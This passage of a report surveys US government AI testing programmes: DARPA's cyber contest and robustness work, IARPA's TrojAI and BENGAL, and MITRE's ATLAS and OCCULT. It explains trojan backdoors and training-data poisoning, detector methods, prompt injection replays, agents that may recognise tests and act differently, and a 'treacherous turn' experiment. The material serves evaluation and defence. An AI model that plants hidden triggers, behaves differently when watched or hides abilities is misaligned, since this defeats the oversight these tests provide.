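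The semi-final in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven and exposed a problem in the rules. A team could get credit for a patch only if its own system had also proved the flaw existed, so a system that was good at fixing flaws but poor at finding them scored badly. In the final, the organisers checked each patch against the proofs from all the teams. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, there were three unscored practice rounds before the final. These gave the organisers a chance to fix the test before the results counted.

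In the final, the seven systems ran on their own for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial language models.

### What the systems found

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the combined results for all the teams:

| Result | Semi-final, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 54 of 63 (86%) |
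| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The improvement is large, but it may not be due only to progress in AI, because the software, the budgets and the rules all changed between the rounds. The teams also patched 11 of the real flaws, though Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. The real flaws are in some ways the best evidence in the contest, since no examiner planted them.

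DARPA gave an average cost of about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is too generous, because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a "task", even a verdict on an alert. The same slides put the total spending on computing and language models at $359,000. Dividing that by the 54 planted and real flaws that the teams patched gives about $6,600 per flaw. This figure is too high for a single system, because seven teams were doing the same work, but it is closer to what a software maintainer would want to know.

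The prizes were much larger than the computing costs. Each finalist won $2 million in the semi-final (DARPA, 2024). In the final, Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 of model credits.

### What the scores measured

Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points and Trail of Bits 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to systems that stopped working. Their group includes members of the winning team and staff of Kudu Dynamics, the contractor that ran the contest, so it had excellent access to the records but was not neutral.

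One challenge used Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, and needed about a terabyte of disk space. Two teams, Trail of Bits and Theori, stalled at around that point, probably because their disks filled up. Another team, Lacrosse, had its controlling computer fail when the computer ran out of memory.

Zhang and colleagues tried ordinary methods on the challenges under laboratory conditions to find out how hard they were. Fuzzing, which feeds a program many altered inputs to make it crash, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Two simple AI agents, given proof of each flaw, patched 31 and 33. A system that used only fuzzing and a simple patching agent, and kept running, would have finished in the top three.

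Language models helped six of the seven systems find between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, mostly where the system knew which code had changed. But a low score could result from a weak method, a full disk or a bad strategy, and the organisers' logs weren't detailed enough to distinguish these causes. That matters little in a competition, but it would be a serious fault in an evaluation that an official relied on. Zhang and colleagues suggest better logs and a baseline system built by the organisers, both of which would cost little compared with the prizes.

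Automatic checks also proved unreliable for judging patches. Experts reviewed patches that had passed every automatic check and judged 38% of those from one of the two simple agents, and 46% of those from the other, to be wrong. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Some of the planted flaws were also unrealistically easy, including backdoors labelled "flag" that a system only had to delete.

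### The winning systems and the models of 2026

Four teams published their systems on the day of the result, and the rules required the other three to publish theirs later. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for putting the technology into software that critical infrastructure uses. Many open-source maintainers have one machine and no budget, so they would find it hard to adopt systems that ran on clusters of cloud computers at a cost of hundreds of dollars per challenge. A Georgia Tech project, OSS-CRS, has begun making the systems easier to use and combine.

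General-purpose models have since made much of this machinery look outdated. One finalist's system had 53 components, and Team Atlanta's used eight different patching agents. When NIST's centre ran ExploitBench, Mythos Preview captured more than half the flags using one simple piece of agent software. Building the attacks required in that test is generally harder than causing the crashes that earned points in DARPA's contest. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to simplify these systems but not to replace conventional tools, because language models still produce false information and give different answers on different runs. That is probably right for checking patches, where getting the same answer every time is valuable.

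The contest is also hard to reuse. DARPA promised to publish the challenges, so newer models may have trained on the answers. To repeat the final with a 2026 model, someone would have to plant new flaws, and DARPA keeps no staff to do this.

### GARD: defences against deceptive inputs

An attacker can sometimes fool an AI system with a small change to what it sees or hears. The right sticker on a tank, for example, might make an image recognition system label it a school bus. According to DARPA's *GARD*, most defences worked only against particular attacks. The programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, looked for defences that would work against broad categories of attack, and for better ways to test those defences.

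GARD's most lasting product is a testbed called Armory, which DARPA (2021) released to the public with datasets and other tools. The tester loads a model, a defence and an attack, then compares the model's performance with and without each. GARD researchers also published "test dummies", defences with known faults, so that evaluators could practise finding the faults.

Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* is a good example of why all the comparisons are necessary. It covers a speech recognition system, scored by the share of words it gets wrong:

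| Condition | No defence | Baseline defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean recordings | 10% | 13% |
| First attack, at its strongest | 27% | 36% |
| Second attack | 46% | 53% |

The defence made the system worse in all three conditions. A tester who looked only at the defended system might have attributed the whole 36% to the attack. Testing a chatbot with and without its safeguards would be similarly useful, since they can also fail to stop attacks while hindering ordinary users.

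GARD's tests were less realistic for physical attacks. In its seventh evaluation, testers digitally pasted deceptive patches onto images from a driving simulator. A patch that works this way may fail in conditions such as rain, because weather and nearby objects change how it looks. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reused the set-up but placed the patches inside the simulated scene, where they were subject to these effects.

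DARPA asked for $10 million for GARD in the 2024 budget year and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. It passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Two Six Technologies, one of the firms that built the Armory testbed, chose to keep it going with a successor, *Armory-library*. The original code was due to be archived in 2024.

### SABER: attacking military AI in the field

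Most demonstrations of attacks on AI take place in laboratories, where the attacker can control the data and examine the model. DARPA's *SABER* (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) concludes that the risks on a battlefield "remain largely unknown". The programme aims to build an exemplary red team that attacks military systems under realistic conditions.

The plan has four stages over 24 months. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months attacking self-driving ground vehicles in a series of exercises, improving its tools between them. It then does the same with drones, and the last stage is for writing up the lessons. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. An enemy could also interfere with the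 sensors, the data links or the surroundings. The partners include the NSA and the Pentagon's office for operational testing.

DARPA announced SABER in March 2025. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year SABER contract worth $4 million, so the work will probably continue into 2028. DARPA has published no results from the exercises.

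SABER targets vehicles that use older kinds of machine learning, so it will reveal little about frontier models. Its practice of attacking the whole system could still apply to them, as could the reusable toolkit that DARPA (2025) lists as a key output.

### AIQ: mathematical guarantees

The third and most ambitious programme, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), is testing whether mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee what a model will be able to do, when, and why. DARPA's *AIQ* criticises the usual practice of giving AI systems quizzes written as if for people, because a model that answers one question correctly may fail a simple rewording of it.

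Ordinary statistics already provides a weak guarantee. Suppose that a tester draws 1,000 questions at random from a large pool and the model gets 900 right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, then gives 95% confidence that the model's accuracy on the whole pool is within 4.3 percentage points of 90%. This holds however the model works inside, but it no longer applies if real users phrase their questions differently from those in the pool or ask about something else. AIQ is an attempt to extend guarantees to these cases, a problem mathematicians call generalisation.

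DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* requires the theory teams to derive results about generalisation and back them with experiments. They can work on a specific problem or on whole classes of problems. A separate evaluation effort supplies the tests. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* describes benchmarks that keep changing and deliberately include material unlike what the models have seen. DARPA is also working with NIST.

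In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a conference talk about AIQ's first year, the programme's manager, Shafto, promised to describe progress and "promising avenues". The talk's summary gives no specific guarantee for any model and says there is still essentially no way even to predict how a model will perform in use. Even a partial result would be valuable, because every government test in this field relies on the assumption that it resembles real use. But a proof needs assumptions about what users will do, and those are hardest to justify when the user is an attacker looking for exceptions.

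### Programmes begun in 2026

The new programme closest to frontier AI safety is AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation and NIST's AI testing centre. DARPA's June announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), describes a plan to give university teams access to large-scale computing and frontier models through a forum due to open that summer. The research covers how models reach their decisions, how to keep them under human control, and how to make them resist attack.

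A longer research guide, also called *AI Forge* (2026), sets out 15 problems, several of them about testing. One is that static benchmarks don't reliably predict how an agent will perform in real use, and that a capable agent may recognise a test and behave differently. The guide calls for tests that change as they run and in which the tester intervenes. Another problem is how to judge an AI system's scientific work when the system knows more than the experts marking it. Eight frontier AI companies took part in the workshop behind the guide, and companies will also sit in the forum. Their involvement is sensible for research on methods, but the companies shouldn't have a say in which failures the universities publish.

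In September, DARPA also asked small businesses to build a simulated market in which AI agents trade with each other while testers look for bias, cooperation and deception. The testbed must work from queries and answers alone, so testers could use it on a closed model without the developer's help. Businesses would have 12 months to build an early version, which must run agents based on at least ten language models, and another 24 months to build the full one. Several new generations of models will be out by then, so the testbed's design matters more than any result about the first models tested.

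### Does DARPA advance what it measures?

DARPA has a stake in AI development. About 70% of its programmes involved AI, machine learning or autonomy in 2024, according to DefenseScoop. One of its 2026 programmes, DICE, is meant to develop groups of AI agents for long missions in contested environments, according to a procurement listing from Govly (2026). DARPA also funded RACER, which developed off-road self-driving vehicles of the general kind that SABER attacks.

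The AI Cyber Challenge paid teams to raise the scores it measured. That is a good idea when higher scores are desirable, as they mostly are for finding and fixing software flaws. But a program that finds a flaw and writes an input to trigger it has done part of an attacker's work. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the same systems also repair the flaws. Their reply is convincing for software that people update promptly, but less so for a hospital machine that runs the same version for years.

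For more dangerous abilities, a prize could reward the safeguard that withstands the most attacks, or the test that best predicts what a model does later in real use. The usual prize for the best performance would be unsuitable, because nobody should pay $4 million to the team whose model gives the most help with making a pathogen.

The military may also have a reason to keep SABER's findings secret. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the program's call seeks tools that create new effects against AI systems, and a weakness that the red team finds in an American drone may well exist in a foreign one. But SABER's managers succeed by exposing weaknesses, so they have little reason to test the vehicles leniently. The conflict of interest is therefore fairly small for published methods, which outsiders can inspect and rerun, and larger for findings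 about particular systems, which outsiders usually can't check.

### Inventing tests and repeating them

Prizes attract people who would never bid for a government contract. The AI Cyber Challenge drew 42 teams and more than 100 collaborating organisations, and it compared very different designs under the same rules. Zhang and colleagues could find its faults because it was open, but nobody outside government can do the same for the NSA's secret benchmark. IARPA's TrojAI also used research contests, which an outside team scored.

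But DARPA works too slowly to test each new release. The AI Cyber Challenge took two years to reach its final, which came nine years after its predecessor's. SABER's first reported contract came eleven months after the program was announced. The British and American institutes took only a week to test Kimi K3, because they had staff, tasks and computers ready.

DARPA's methods therefore need an organisation to maintain them permanently, and NIST's centre is the obvious candidate because it is already a partner in AI Forge. DARPA's call for the simulated market requires the contractor to deliver the source code by month 21 and write a plan to hand the project over. DARPA could put the same terms in every contract for a test method. It would also have to help pay for the upkeep, because the centre's small budget won't cover new testbeds and a steady supply of new questions for them.

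## IARPA: research contests scored by an outside team

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) is the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's 18 intelligence organisations. IARPA typically pays several teams ("performers") to compete on the same problem, and pays other organisations (the "test-and-evaluation team") to build the test data, hide some of it from the performers and score the results.

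### Settling an argument about forecasting

IARPA's best-known contest, which ran from 2011 to 2015, asked rival teams to estimate the probabilities of hundreds of future events in world politics, such as a country leaving the eurozone by a certain date. Experts disagreed about whether amateurs could forecast such events, and whether training or teamwork would help. IARPA gave every team the same questions and graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

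The winner was the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteers led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. By Tetlock's account, it beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other university teams. The project also randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions and found that a short training course and working in teams each improved accuracy.

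Nobody could leak the answers, because they did not exist when the forecasters submitted their predictions. Rival AI testers could settle some of their disputes the same way, by predicting which faults users will find in a new model and checking the results a few months later.

### What a trojan is

IARPA's main contest on AI security, TrojAI, began in 2020, and its competing teams finished in December 2024. A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that someone hides in an AI model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model otherwise works normally, so an ordinary test is unlikely to reveal it. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a system that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but that an attacker has trained to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. In a language model, the trigger could be a phrase or a topic, and the hidden behaviour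 could be writing insecure code.

Attackers usually plant a trojan by adding poisoned examples to the training data. Developers take so much data from the internet, and reuse so many published models, that they can't check everything. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which poisoning 0.1% of a language model's initial training data was enough for three of four kinds of attack to survive later safety training.

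TrojAI dealt with the case of a buyer who has the finished model, including its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), but can't see how the seller trained it. The teams had to write software to examine a model and estimate the probability that it contained a trojan.

### How NIST ran the contest

To score a detector, testers need to know in advance which models contain trojans. NIST produced 19,264 models for this purpose with Sandia, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University. About half of the models contained trojans.

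For an image model, the testers put a trigger into some of the training pictures, changed the labels on those pictures and trained the model on the mixture. They then checked that the model was accurate on normal pictures, because a badly trained model that keeps confusing two road signs can look as if it has a trojan. The testers also trained about 28,000 more models that were not accurate enough or that they didn't need.

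Most rounds had three sets of models. Teams could download the training set and use it to build their detectors. NIST kept the test set hidden and used it for the official scores. It also hid a holdout set, to check whether teams had gradually learned about the test set by submitting many versions of their software.

Each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program and uploaded it, at most about twice a day. NIST ran the program on a virtual machine with no network connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard. The teams never saw the hidden models, so they couldn't inspect them by hand or intervene when a detector performed poorly.

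The original scoring rule, cross-entropy, caused problems because it heavily penalized confident mistakes. A detector's score for each model was −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer, and lower was better. Always answering 50% scores 0.69. The early target was 0.345, which a detector could reach by giving the correct answer a probability of 71% every time. Giving a wrong answer a probability of 90% scores 2.3, and giving it 99.9% scores 6.9, although both would equally mislead a buyer who wants a yes or no. Teams therefore spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme answers.

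IARPA later made AUC the main measure. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### How well the detectors did

The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but works best on small models and when there are clean models to compare against. Trigger inversion searches for an input that reliably sets off suspicious behaviour. It needs much more computing, but was arguably more successful, especially as the models got larger.

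These are the best trigger-inversion scores that Reese and colleagues list for a selection of rounds, except that the last row covers every detector submitted:

| Round | Type of model | Hidden test models | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 100 | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of text | 504 | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Finding objects in images | 144 | 0.96 |
| July 2023 | Game-playing agents | 238 | 1.00 |
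| November 2023 | Detecting Android malware | 120 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Detecting hostile network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 1.00 |
| October 2024 | Large language models trained to follow instructions | 136 | below 0.6 |

The perfect score in April 2024 is limited evidence of how well the detector works, because the test had only 12 models. A detector that judges each model correctly 90% of the time would have at least a 28% chance of a perfect score. The trojans were also simple, with a fixed phrase triggering a fixed response.

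The team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts took advantage of this with a detector called BAIT, which searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If someone has trained it to give a fixed response, each token of that response makes the next one very likely, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the model's vocabulary as a possible start and looks for a sentence that the model completes with unusually high probability. In the team's own tests on 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. It would probably miss a trojan with no fixed response, such as one that makes a model write subtly insecure code.

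The October 2024 round failed, with the detectors' cross-entropy above 1.0, worse than answering 50% every time. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem and say that triggers based on ideas or on the course of a conversation make the traditional methods obsolete.

Triggers in the April models worked more than 95% of the time, so the testers also tried the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose triggers were less reliable. The worst of the four did roughly as well as guessing. An attacker who accepts some failures may therefore get a trojan that is much harder to find. The same change made little difference on an earlier set of question-answering models, where the typical drop in AUC was less than 0.05.

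### What hidden data did not prevent

When NIST checked one of the image rounds, scores on the holdout set were about as good as those on the test set. So the teams had not learned the hidden answers through repeated submissions, which a hidden test is mainly meant to prevent.

But many detectors were specialised for the kind of model in their own round. One team did well on the third set of image models and poorly on the second and fourth, although the models in all three sets did the same basic job. Another team's software became more general with each round, but moving from images to text took a lot of work. NIST warns on the leaderboard that the scores apply only to the dataset tested and don't measure a detector's general quality.

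False alarms are another difficulty. A clean model can learn a bad shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may mistake this for a trojan. False alarms would also be a more serious problem in practice than they seemed in the contest, where half the models had trojans. Trojans are presumably much rarer among the models a buyer would check, so most warnings could be false. Anthropic's nuclear classifier faces the same problem because dangerous conversations are rare.

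The testers found that combining detectors helped, and that combinations of different teams' detectors did better than combinations from a single team. This is a good argument for paying several teams even after one has taken the lead.

### Removing a trojan

Throwing away an expensive model because of one hidden fault is wasteful, so the later rounds also asked teams to repair models. The testers scored the repairs with a measure called fidelity:

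fidelity = (share of the trojan's success rate removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

A repair that cuts the trigger's success rate from 95% to 19% (an 80% reduction) and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81% (90% of the original) has a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model, only the share of accuracy kept counts, so an unnecessary repair that reduces accuracy lowers the score.

This is a sensible measure for comparing repairs, but a buyer may not want to trade one part of it for the other. A power company could reasonably reject a model whose trigger still works 19% of the time, however accurate the model is. None of the methods could guarantee that a trojan had been removed.

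### What TrojAI left behind

The programme's researchers produced more than 150 publications, according to SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. Outsiders have also used its public data, including the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, which used it to develop a kind of firewall for AI agents. Still, IARPA had hoped more outside researchers would participate.

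Kristopher Reese, who managed TrojAI, told SIGNAL Media that he would like an organisation to act as an "Underwriters Lab" for AI models, a reference to the American company that certifies the safety of electrical goods. Such an organisation could check models before the government buys them. The October 2024 results suggest that a "no trojans found" certificate would currently mean very little for a large language model.

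### BENGAL

IARPA's programme on language models is BENGAL, short for Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations. Its aim, in IARPA's *BENGAL Presentation* (2023), is to let intelligence agencies "work resiliently with imperfect models". IARPA's *BENGAL* lists three subjects:

- detecting and reducing hallucinations (false or unsupported answers) without making the model worse at drawing correct conclusions
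- stopping a model from revealing sensitive information, including secrets that a user could work out by combining harmless facts
- getting reliable information out of biased, incomplete or deliberately poisoned sources.

The second subject is especially relevant to the national laboratories, because a model might arrive at nuclear secrets by combining public facts. Los Alamos is the test-and-evaluation partner. The competing teams come from Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California.

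IARPA called for proposals in November 2023, with a deadline of February 2024, but the two-year programme was not due to begin until 2026. IARPA has announced no results. The delay is awkward because IARPA defined the problem in the year after ChatGPT appeared, and models have changed a lot since then. The three subjects are broad enough to remain useful if the teams test current models.

### IARPA after the cuts to its parent office

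ODNI's staff fell from slightly under 2,000 when President Trump returned to office in January 2025 to about 1,500 by August, according to Defense One's *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* (2025). The director, Tulsi Gabbard, then announced a further cut to about 1,300, according to CBS News' *Gabbard cutting Director of National Intelligence staff by roughly 40%*. ODNI expected to save at least $700 million a year, including about $29 million from its centre for counterproliferation and biosecurity and $10 million from its centre for cyber threats, both of which cover subjects that matter a great deal for AI testing.

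IARPA has survived so far. The government doesn't publish IARPA's budget, so outsiders can't tell how much of the cut fell on research. More changes may follow, since the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in May, would abolish other units and offices.

IARPA has also started a faster way of buying technology. Its Solutions Marketplace takes proposals from companies every month until July 2027, with a special focus on cybersecurity and AI security. According to *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026), agencies can choose from proposals that have already passed a review, without starting a new competition. This could get a testing tool to an agency much sooner than a programme like BENGAL. But a review of proposals is weaker evidence than a score on hidden data, so it would be a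 shame if the marketplace replaced the contests.

### Contests and release dates

A new contest takes far too long to help decide whether a company should release a model. Meta's LLaMA, one of the first large language models that TrojAI could use, came out in February 2023, and the first TrojAI round on such models was 14 months later, in April 2024. The executive order on hacking tests gives the government at most 30 days.

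Much of the work is preparing the test models. A single image model took 5 to 10 hours to train on a high-end chip, so the 1,583 models for the February 2021 round needed roughly 8,000 to 16,000 hours of chip time. Large language models take much more, which is probably why the April 2024 round had so few models.

Running a finished detector is much quicker. NIST required official entries to follow a common format so that it could rerun them later and retrain them on similar models. An agency that maintained a collection of these detectors could probably run them on a new model within the 30 days. However, it would need the model's weights, which developers of closed models rarely share. The detectors would also have to work on much larger models than those in TrojAI, the largest of which had 9 billion parameters (individual weights). The programme did not cover advanced reasoning models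 or AI agents.

The scoring team's independence also has limits. It had no stake in which competitor won, but IARPA paid both the team and the competitors, and IARPA belongs to an office whose agencies want to use AI. This is a fairly small problem for trojans, because a spy agency has good reason to find out if someone has sabotaged its software. It would be a bigger problem if the contest tested the safety of a model the agencies already rely on. The competitors also helped to write the final report, so some of its praise for particular detectors comes from the people who built them.

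The contest format may be most useful for checking how well evaluation groups find dangerous abilities. A government team could train a model to hide a dangerous ability unless the user enters a password, mix it with ordinary models, and ask several groups to find it. If a group missed the hidden ability half the time, officials would know how much to trust its next report that a model has no dangerous abilities. The team could do this between model releases, when nobody is waiting for a result.

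Planted faults may still differ from faults that arise on their own. TrojAI's testers tried to produce a "treacherous turn", in which an AI agent behaves well while an observer can stop it and misbehaves afterwards. None appeared naturally in the simple environments they tried, even though they designed the rewards to encourage one. They easily planted similar behaviour by poisoning the training data. A contest could therefore measure how well detectors find planted deception, but a good score would be only indirect evidence that they could find deception a model had learned by itself.

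## MITRE and similar research centres: operational testing and incident sharing

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, works more on what goes wrong when people use or attack a system than on detecting faults that testers planted, as contests such as TrojAI do. It catalogues attacks on AI, tests AI tools for federal agencies, and pools safety data from airlines that don't want competitors to see their individual records.

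MITRE grew out of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in 1958 to work on air defence. It now runs six FFRDCs, according to MITRE's *R&D Centers*:

| Centre | Sponsor |
|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | Defense Department |
| Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury and Internal Revenue Service, with three co-sponsors |
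| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Department of Homeland Security |
| Health FFRDC | Department of Health and Human Services |
| National Cybersecurity FFRDC | NIST |

MITRE announced that NIST had renewed its contract for the last of these until 2029. In December 2025 NIST also picked MITRE to run two new centres, one to promote AI in manufacturing and one to use AI to protect critical infrastructure. MITRE (2025) said its experience would help to "achieve AI-dominance", so it has some of the same mixed motives as the national laboratories.

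### ATLAS

ATLAS is MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of hacking methods, which security teams use widely. Both list tactics (an attacker's goals, such as stealing data) and techniques (ways of achieving them). ATLAS adds defences and case studies.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). EC-Council, a company that trains security staff, gives a newer count of 170 techniques and 57 case studies. If the 170 includes sub-techniques, as seems likely, the total has grown by about half, from 112 to 170. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly and grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" means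 a real attacker has used it.

One of the case studies concerns Ray, a program that spreads AI computing jobs across many machines. Its job-submission system did not check whether users had permission. Security scans missed this because people disagreed about whether it was a flaw or a feature. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes how unknown attackers exploited this gap for seven months to steal data and mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines, at an estimated cost of almost $1 billion. No test of a language model would have found the fault, because it was in the software around the model.

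Analysts can also use ATLAS to find the steps that many attacks share. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a MITRE group that works with companies, did this for incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. It looked for "chokepoint" techniques because blocking one could stop several kinds of attack.

For an evaluator, ATLAS is mainly a checklist. A red team that has tried 40 of the 170 techniques can report which 130 it left out. But the catalogue doesn't show how often a technique works against a given model. Counting techniques is also a poor way to measure danger. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study for Anthropic, mapped a year of real attacks involving AI onto ATT&CK and casts doubt on the assumption that attackers who use more techniques pose more risk.

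MITRE is trying to turn some entries into repeatable tests. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE staff have written code that replays prompt injection attacks on company chatbots. These attacks place malicious instructions in the text a model reads. The staff plan to connect the code to Caldera, MITRE's tool for automating practice attacks. Sixteen companies contributed to this phase of the work, including Microsoft, which also develops AI models. Microsoft's involvement is harmless in a public catalogue that anyone can check, but it would matter more if the same MITRE staff were judging Microsoft's models.

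### Testing AI tools in use

MITRE opened its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab in McLean, Virginia, in March 2024 (MITRE, 2024). Federal agencies can bring in an AI system at any stage, from an idea to a tool already in use. MITRE's staff red-team it, run it in a simulated workplace, or watch people work with it. The lab focuses on uses such as health care, transport and national security, and MITRE planned to open it to private companies as well.

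This kind of testing can catch problems that a benchmark would miss. Suppose an agency wants a language model to summarise benefit claims for its clerks. The laboratory could plant 50 errors in the claims and see how many the clerks notice. If they catch 45 when reading the claims themselves but only 30 when reading the model's summaries, the agency has a problem even if the model scored well when tested on its own. MITRE's public descriptions of the laboratory give its methods but no test results, so outsiders can't tell how good its work is.

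### OCCULT, an early test of hacking skill

MITRE's best-documented test of language models is OCCULT, which its staff began in spring 2024. Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (*OCCULT*, 2025) wanted tests that were closer to a real attack than hacking puzzles are. They classified each test by the ATT&CK tactics it covered, the reasoning it required and the model's role, which could be answering a human attacker's questions, working with other attack software, or carrying out the attack alone.

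MITRE researchers built three benchmarks. The first, TACTL, consists of multiple-choice questions about attack scenarios, with details such as usernames changed to make the answers harder to memorise. In the second, a model receives data about a simulated Windows network and must find routes an attacker could take, which hackers and defenders usually do with a program called BloodHound. In the third, the model types commands in a simulated network called CyberLayer and gets realistic replies.

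These are some of the scores, as reported in Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| TACTL, 30 questions | DeepSeek-R1 100%, Mixtral 8x22B 60% |
| TACTL, 183 questions | DeepSeek-R1 91.8%, GPT-4o 85.2% |
| Finding high-value targets in network data | Llama 3.1 405B 52.5% |
| Spreading through the simulated network | Llama 3.1 70B took 8 steps, Command R+ took 34 |

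DeepSeek-R1's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because a model that gets 91.8% of such questions right would answer 30 in a row correctly about 8% of the time. Its lead over GPT-4o on the longer test was 12 questions. A more basic weakness of multiple-choice tests is that it is hard to write questions that resist memorisation and still reflect real attacks, as *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) notes.

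The simulation was more informative because it recorded how much evidence an attack left behind. Llama left 32 traces on the network and Command R+ left 200. All the models set off three to five times as many alerts as human attackers.

These scores are now only of historical interest. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that the AI of April 2026 made hacking far more accessible than the language models of 2025 had. Irregular developed *CyScenarioBench*, a newer test built on long scenarios, after observing that existing hacking benchmarks are becoming saturated.

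The consulting firm Booz Allen has since ranked 18 models by their performance in simulated attacks. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Claude Mythos scored 80 and the next best model 49. Given one stolen employee password, Mythos took administrator control of the network on every attempt. It was also the only model to break in without a password and then take over the network. But Booz Allen found that adding a cheap piece of software to a low-ranked model could upset the ranking, so testing models alone may miss what an attacker could build with them.

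OCCULT's focus on stealth is still useful because the later test of Kimi K3 did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. MITRE's staff also have a good record of anticipating attackers. In 2025, Ukraine's cyber response team reported that Russian hackers had deployed LameHug, a program that uses a language model to write its attack commands as it runs. A MITRE engineer said in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* (2025) that MITRE's team had built a nearly identical prototype in its laboratory.

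### How airlines pool their safety data

MITRE's experience with airlines may be harder for other testers to copy than its hacking tests. Since 2007, MITRE has managed the data for Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The FAA pays for the programme and governs it jointly with the industry.

Airlines supply ASIAS with flight recorder data and with safety reports from pilots and mechanics. ASIAS also draws on reports from air traffic controllers and public data on weather and traffic. In 2019 the participants included 47 airlines, 88 business aircraft operators and 12 universities, according to NBAA (2019), a trade association for business aviation.

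MITRE removes operators' identities and combines the records. In a 2013 report on the FAA programme, the Transportation Department's inspector general describes MITRE as a "trusted data steward", which must keep the data confidential and use it only as the ASIAS Executive Board directs. NBAA calls confidentiality and non-punitive reporting the programme's founding values. Pilots who report their mistakes help others avoid them, but few would do so if the main result were a fine.

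An airline can compare its record with an anonymous industry average. Suppose its aircraft set off warnings of nearby high ground on 6 of every 10,000 approaches to an airport. If the average there is also 6, the approach route probably needs changing, but if it is 1, the airline should look at its pilots. Industry and government safety experts also use the combined data to recommend changes. According to ASIAS's *About*, in 2014 they adopted their first safety measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without waiting for an accident. Crash investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) get summaries under an agreement described in AvioNews' *US Aviation industry, FAA share safety information with NTSB*.

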